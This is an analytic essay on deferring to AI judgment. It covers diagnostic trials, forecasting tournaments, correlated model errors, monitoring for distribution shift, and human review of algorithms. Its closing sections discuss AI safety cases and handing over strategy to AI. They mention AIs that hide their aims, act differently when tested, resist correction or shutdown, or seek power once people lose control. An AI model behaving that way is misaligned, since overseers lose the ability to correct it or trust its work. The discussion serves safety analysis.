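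Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors worked faster with the AI software Prof. Valmed than with ordinary tools, but no more accurately. They took 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 without it. The share of correct first choices rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3 to 35.0 percent with ordinary tools. Doctors rated the software's support more highly, and the researchers saw signs of overreliance. The trial had only 82 physicians, so it could have missed a modest difference in accuracy in either direction.

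The two studies are compatible because Microsoft measured a program working alone, while ALLIANCE measured doctors using a different program, which they could ignore or trust too much. A program's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a doctor who uses it.

Letting doctors look things up raised their accuracy by 14 points in Microsoft's test and by about 12 in the control group of ALLIANCE. Some laboratory comparisons ban references, so they measure human error under conditions that working doctors don't face.

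NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study that came closer to real work, comparing the two on the records of emergency patients. Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the AI would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital. That would be a shift in the length and complexity of the record, even if the disease were the same. The researchers called for trials that follow patients forward in time.

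### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of these problems. The website Metaculus runs contests in which AI bots and professional forecasters put probabilities on the same future events. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The answers can't have leaked, because the events haven't happened when the forecasts are made.

In spring 2026, bots on Metaculus forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten best bots based on the other questions, then compared that team with the professionals on the 99 shared questions. Choosing the bots on the shared questions would have favored those that had been lucky on them.

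On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If it rains after the humans said 60 percent and the bots said 54, the bots score 100 × ln(0.54/0.60), or about −10.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

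| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability 18 percent lower than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 would mean about 0.3 percent lower. The summer gap was far from statistically significant (P = .935), but Metaculus warned after the spring contest that such a result doesn't prove the teams are equal. The summer P value implies a confidence interval from about −6.6 to 6.1, so either team could be ahead by several points. If scores varied as much as they did in spring, a contest would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of one point.

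An average can hide differences here too. In spring the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots scored 3.47 on numerical questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, though only nine questions were multiple-choice. In the summer contest four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best.

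The tournaments also test how bots and people handle a changing world, since both have to forecast this year's elections and share prices from what they learned last year. Each season repeats the test with new events. However, the score measures the gap between the teams, not how much a change in the world has affected either one. The questions also have to resolve within months, so a good record on them is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040.

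Measurements of people can go out of date before anyone repeats them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. The institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from those. It can add new models to the benchmark as they come out, but to collect new human forecasts it would have to recruit and pay superforecasters again.

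### Where the machine's error was better known

The machine's error was clearly better known than the human's in sepsis prediction and in driving, except for fatal crashes. For cars, the main reason is reporting. Cruise and Zoox ran the same kind of machine as Waymo and had to report their crashes, but the insurers' researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo had published its mileage. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, according to TechSpot. Human drivers can be measured too if their driving is well recorded, as shown by the Uber figure, which covers 139 million miles in San Francisco. Sensors make it easy for an automated car to record a crash, but a camera and a mileage log would do much the same for a human taxi driver.

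Using a machine did more to make errors measurable in the case of sepsis, because Epic's model records a score for every patient and there is no comparable record of nurses' and doctors' suspicions. But the first version's scores were of little use to hospitals until outside researchers compared them with patients' diagnoses. Before that, Epic had been free to choose both how to define sepsis and which results to report.

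For diagnosis by language models, neither the human nor the machine error rate is known outside written cases and stored records. In breast screening and forecasting, where people and machines worked under the same rules and someone recorded the outcomes, the human error rate was measured as well as that of the machine or the team using it.

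## Whether a known error rate makes deference safer

The third premise of the argument for deference is that a judge with a known error rate is safer to rely on than one whose error rate is unknown. Suppose a radiologist is wrong on 8 percent of films and a program is wrong on 4 percent in familiar conditions, but a shift such as a new virus would raise the program's error rate to 20 percent. If *q* is the chance of such a shift, the program's expected error rate is 4(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 4 + 16*q* percent. That is lower than the radiologist's 8 percent only if *q* is below 25 percent.

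More testing on familiar films does little to settle the choice. If a small test shows that the program's error rate on them is between 3 and 5 percent, the break-even chance of a shift is between 20 and 29 percent. If a huge test showed that the error rate was exactly 4 percent, the break-even chance would be 25 percent, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the actual chance of a shift is 10 percent or 40.

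Knowing a program's error rate does not by itself make deferring to it safer. Suppose an untested radiologist is equally likely to have an error rate of 4 or 12 percent. The expected rate is 8 percent, so a program known to be wrong on 9 percent of films is the worse choice. Knowing an error rate helps when the hospital can act on it, for example by paying for second readings or replacing a radiologist whose rate turns out to be 12 percent.

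The example also assumes that the radiologist's error rate stays the same after the shift. If it rose to 12 percent, the program would be the better choice as long as the chance of a shift was below 33 percent. The hospital therefore needs to know how both the radiologist and the program respond to new conditions, which it can't learn by testing them in familiar ones.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose a missed disease does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and count each false alarm as 1. Per 100 patients, the radiologist makes one miss and seven false alarms, for a total harm of 17. The program makes one miss and three false alarms, for a total of 13. After a shift, the program makes five misses and 15 false alarms, for a total of 65. With harm weighted this way, the program does less expected harm than the radiologist only if the chance of a shift is below about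 8 percent. If three of the program's four errors in familiar conditions were misses, its total there would be 31, and the radiologist would be the better choice even with no chance of a shift.

### Catching a shift early

Supporters of deference can reply that the hospital doesn't have to keep using a program that has started to fail. Suppose the hospital labels 30 randomly chosen new films and raises an alarm if the program got four or more wrong. If the error rate has risen to 20 percent, the alarm will go off about 88 percent of the time. If the rate is still 4 percent, the alarm will go off about 3 percent of the time.

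Repeating the check every month makes it more likely to catch the shift, since the chance of missing it twice in a row is only 1.5 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises to 31 percent, but a false alarm does little harm if the hospital responds by labeling more films. Smaller shifts are harder to catch. If the program's error rate rose to 10 percent, which is worse than the radiologist's, each check would detect the change only about 35 percent of the time.

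This can change the original decision. Suppose a shift comes at the start of the year, and the hospital notices after two months and goes back to its radiologist. The average error rate for the year is 10 percent instead of 20, and the program is the better choice unless the chance of a shift is above 67 percent. If the hospital takes six months to notice, the break-even point falls to 40 percent. If it takes a year, the check doesn't help, and the break-even point is 25 percent again.

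Much therefore depends on how soon the labels arrive. A hospital that orders CT scans for 30 patients could have them within days. A breast cancer the program missed may take a year or more to surface, and a bank may wait even longer to learn whether a borrower repays. A small clinic without a scanner might get no labels at all. The 30 cases also have to be a random sample, because doctors who follow up only the patients the program flagged will never count its misses.

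Wrong labels also cause false alarms. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, independently of the program's own mistakes, the false alarm rate rises from 3 to about 26 percent.

The hospital could run the same check on its radiologists, but it would need more labels. Because a radiologist starts from an error rate of 8 percent, the hospital would have to set the alarm at six errors to keep false alarms near 3 percent. It would then catch a rise in the error rate to 20 percent only 57 percent of the time. The hospital would also need 300 labels to check ten radiologists who read different films, but only 30 to check ten copies of one program handling the same mix of patients.

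A hospital can switch off a program in minutes if people are still there to do the work, but they may not always be. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. A hospital that had let its radiologists go would have nobody to take over if the program had to be switched off.

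Repairing the program takes longer than stopping it, because developers need labeled examples of the new cases to retrain and retest it. They can then send the new version to every hospital at once. People have to learn one by one. The volunteers who labeled ImageNet photographs trained for about two months, but an experienced radiologist may need only a short notice describing what the new virus looks like on a film.

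### The same model everywhere

When many organizations use the same program, they can all fail together. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 10 percent chance of a bad year. If each relies on its own staff and the bad years occur independently, about ten hospitals will have one, and the chance that 25 or more will is less than one in 50,000. If they all use one program, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 will have a bad year.

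The expected number of errors is the same whether hospitals fail together or separately, so shared failure is an objection to shared programs only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. It often does. For example, patients can go to a neighboring hospital when one is failing, but not when all of them are. But a shared failure is easier to detect, because 100 hospitals that each label 30 films can pool 3,000 to check the program. It is also easier to fix, because one repair works everywhere.

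Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and much of the research concerns hiring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* summarizes the debate. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that employers can be worse off when they all rank applicants with the same algorithm. Peng and Garg replied that applicants may gain on average, since those who get offers tend to get several and can choose among them. Another worry is that some applicants will be rejected by every employer.

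*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested that last possibility with real résumés and 20 language models. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would have got no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. Any sensible employers would presumably have rejected some of these people as unqualified, so the 20 percent isn't a count of mistakes. But the result shows that even when firms choose among many models, an applicant has far fewer independent chances than there are firms.

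Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Suppose two readers each clear 10 percent of the patients who are sick. If their errors are unrelated, both will clear the same sick patient only 1 percent of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the general case. When both readers have the same error rate *p*, it becomes:

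chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

*ρ* is the correlation between the two readers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With *ρ* at 0.36, both readers miss 4.2 percent of the sick patients. With *ρ* at 1, as when a hospital runs the same fixed program twice, both readings miss the same 10 percent, so the second catches no one the first missed.

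Choosing a more accurate second model can matter more than choosing one from a different developer, which is how people often try to reduce *ρ*. Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of mixing model families on 15 open-weight models, using simple formulas to determine from a model's internal calculations whether it classified a claim as true. With one type of formula, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

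Voting among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

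Voting among models, or choosing one of them, cannot give the right answer to a question that they all get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.0 to 8.1). Some of those failures could be errors in the answer key, which would look the same in the results.

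Different people's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information:

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli estimated that ten human answers to a question are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16.

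The comparison favors people somewhat because the correct answer to each question was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and the human votes came from those same annotators. Kohli also treated the annotators as interchangeable, so the estimate can't detect groups of people who share a habit. Still, the estimate fits the 2011 fingerprint study, in which no two examiners made the same false identification. A hospital that replaces two radiologists with two models should therefore measure how often both models miss the same disease, since their separate error rates don't show this.

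### Adding a human reviewer

Many organizations hope to avoid the choice by having a person check the machine's answers. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an official can satisfy that rule by approving whatever the machine recommends. Others call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, or tell officials to use their own discretion.

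Most of the evidence that Green reviews suggests that people are poor at judging when to defer to a machine. They accept wrong recommendations, fail to act when the machine gives no warning, and reject recommendations that were right. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training and instructions to verify the machine's output don't remove the problem, and explanations can make people trust the machine more even when it is wrong. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and a minority of bail judges improved on a risk score.

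Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make results worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the program's wrong answers but also changes 5 percent of its right ones. In familiar conditions, review raises the error rate from 4 percent to 6.8 percent (2 + 4.8). After a shift, it lowers the rate from 20 percent to 14 percent (10 + 4). With these numbers, review is never the best option, because the program alone is best if the chance of a shift is below 25 percent and the radiologist alone is best if it is higher.

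A reviewer who corrected 80 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled only 2 percent of the right ones would lower the error rates to 2.7 and 5.6 percent, which beats both alternatives however likely a shift is. Whether review makes deference safer therefore depends on two more error rates, both the reviewer's, and an organization that adds a reviewer without measuring those rates has no basis for claiming an improvement. Green argues that untested oversight creates a "false sense of security" and lets agencies blame front-line staff for a bad system. Green wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

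Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

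In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review works worst when the machine is more accurate than the person, which is also when the case for deferring to it is strongest.

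More recent AI systems have not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, an arrangement similar to that in the Swedish screening trial, where software decided which mammograms needed two radiologists. The agents may have misread papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

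Neither meta-analysis lists a change of conditions among the factors it compares, although protection against such changes is a main reason to keep a reviewer. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy in an ordinary year could still be worth having if they catch the machine's errors when conditions change. An organization could test this by slipping cases of a new kind, with wrong machine answers attached, into the reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer catches.

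### Tasks whose answers nobody can check

All of these remedies require someone to find out the right answer eventually. There is no prospect of that for some of the work people may want to hand to AI, including long-term strategy and much AI safety research. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The first three are that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls are strong enough to prevent one, and that the system is trustworthy despite being able to cause one. The fourth, for much more powerful systems, is "deference to credible AI advisors".

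Before deferring to AI advisors, a developer would need evidence that they are at least as capable as the people they replace in every skill the task requires, and that they use those skills honestly when nobody can check the result. Good performance on checkable work is better evidence of capability than of honesty, because an AI hiding its aims would also do well on work that people could check.

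Redwood Research sets out similar requirements in more detail. The AIs must not secretly work against the people who rely on them, and they must accept correction and shutdown. They must also try hard on vague, open-ended problems and have judgment about as good as the best human experts'. They must keep meeting these requirements through the equivalent of decades of human work, much of it spent building their own successors.

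The post proposes several kinds of test. Developers could keep one field of research out of an AI's training data and see whether it makes sensible progress there. They could ask it to reproduce research that a group completed but never published. They could also train a series of AIs with progressively weaker human supervision, measure how much worse they behave, and extrapolate the trend to tasks that people can't supervise at all. Redwood Research expects useful evidence from such tests but not high assurance. It also assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

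None of this produces an error rate for the work itself. Measuring one takes many similar cases, but a decision about how to manage the arrival of much more capable AI may happen only once. It also takes correct answers to compare against, which are missing here. Redwood Research points out that checking a project equivalent to several years of work could take people months or years, and that in philosophy and other conceptual work, even unlimited effort may not produce a reliable answer. If developers use human opinion in place of correct answers, they may select an AI that copies human mistakes. The tests described above yield error rates for other tasks, so applying those rates here depends on the second premise holding across a much larger shift than a move between hospitals.

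The post puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at above 90 percent, followed by a question mark, if they have a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers. This is an informed person's forecast and may be reasonable, but it isn't a measurement.

Developers could try to work up in small steps to tasks that people cannot check. People would check an AI's three-month projects, that AI would check a successor's six-month projects, and so on. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. If each step had a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault in seven steps would be about 30 percent. Later AIs might find and repair earlier faults, which would lower that figure. But nobody could measure the 5 percent, because it counts only unnoticed faults.

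AIs that check one another can miss errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no labels. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. In one of their illustrations, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and the check exposes six of those errors because the models also accepted the true claim. In the other four, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check can't distinguish from agreement on the right answer. Two AIs with the same mistaken view of strategy could therefore pass the check every time.

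Human strategists have no known error rate on these questions either. Redwood Research acknowledges that AI safety researchers disagree strongly about what to do, and where they give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, some of them must be wrong. The third premise therefore favors neither side here, but the two options differ in how easily people could recover from a mistake. Under the full deference that the post describes, people would no longer have effective control over the AIs, so they would be in trouble if the AIs turned out to be seeking power for themselves. A hospital can switch off its X-ray program after four errors in 30 films, but people who had fully deferred might detect errors and be unable to act on them. Redwood Research says deferring in a rush poses huge risks and would much prefer more time for safety work. It also discusses a partial handover, in which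 people keep the strategic decisions for as long as they can and defer only on other tasks.
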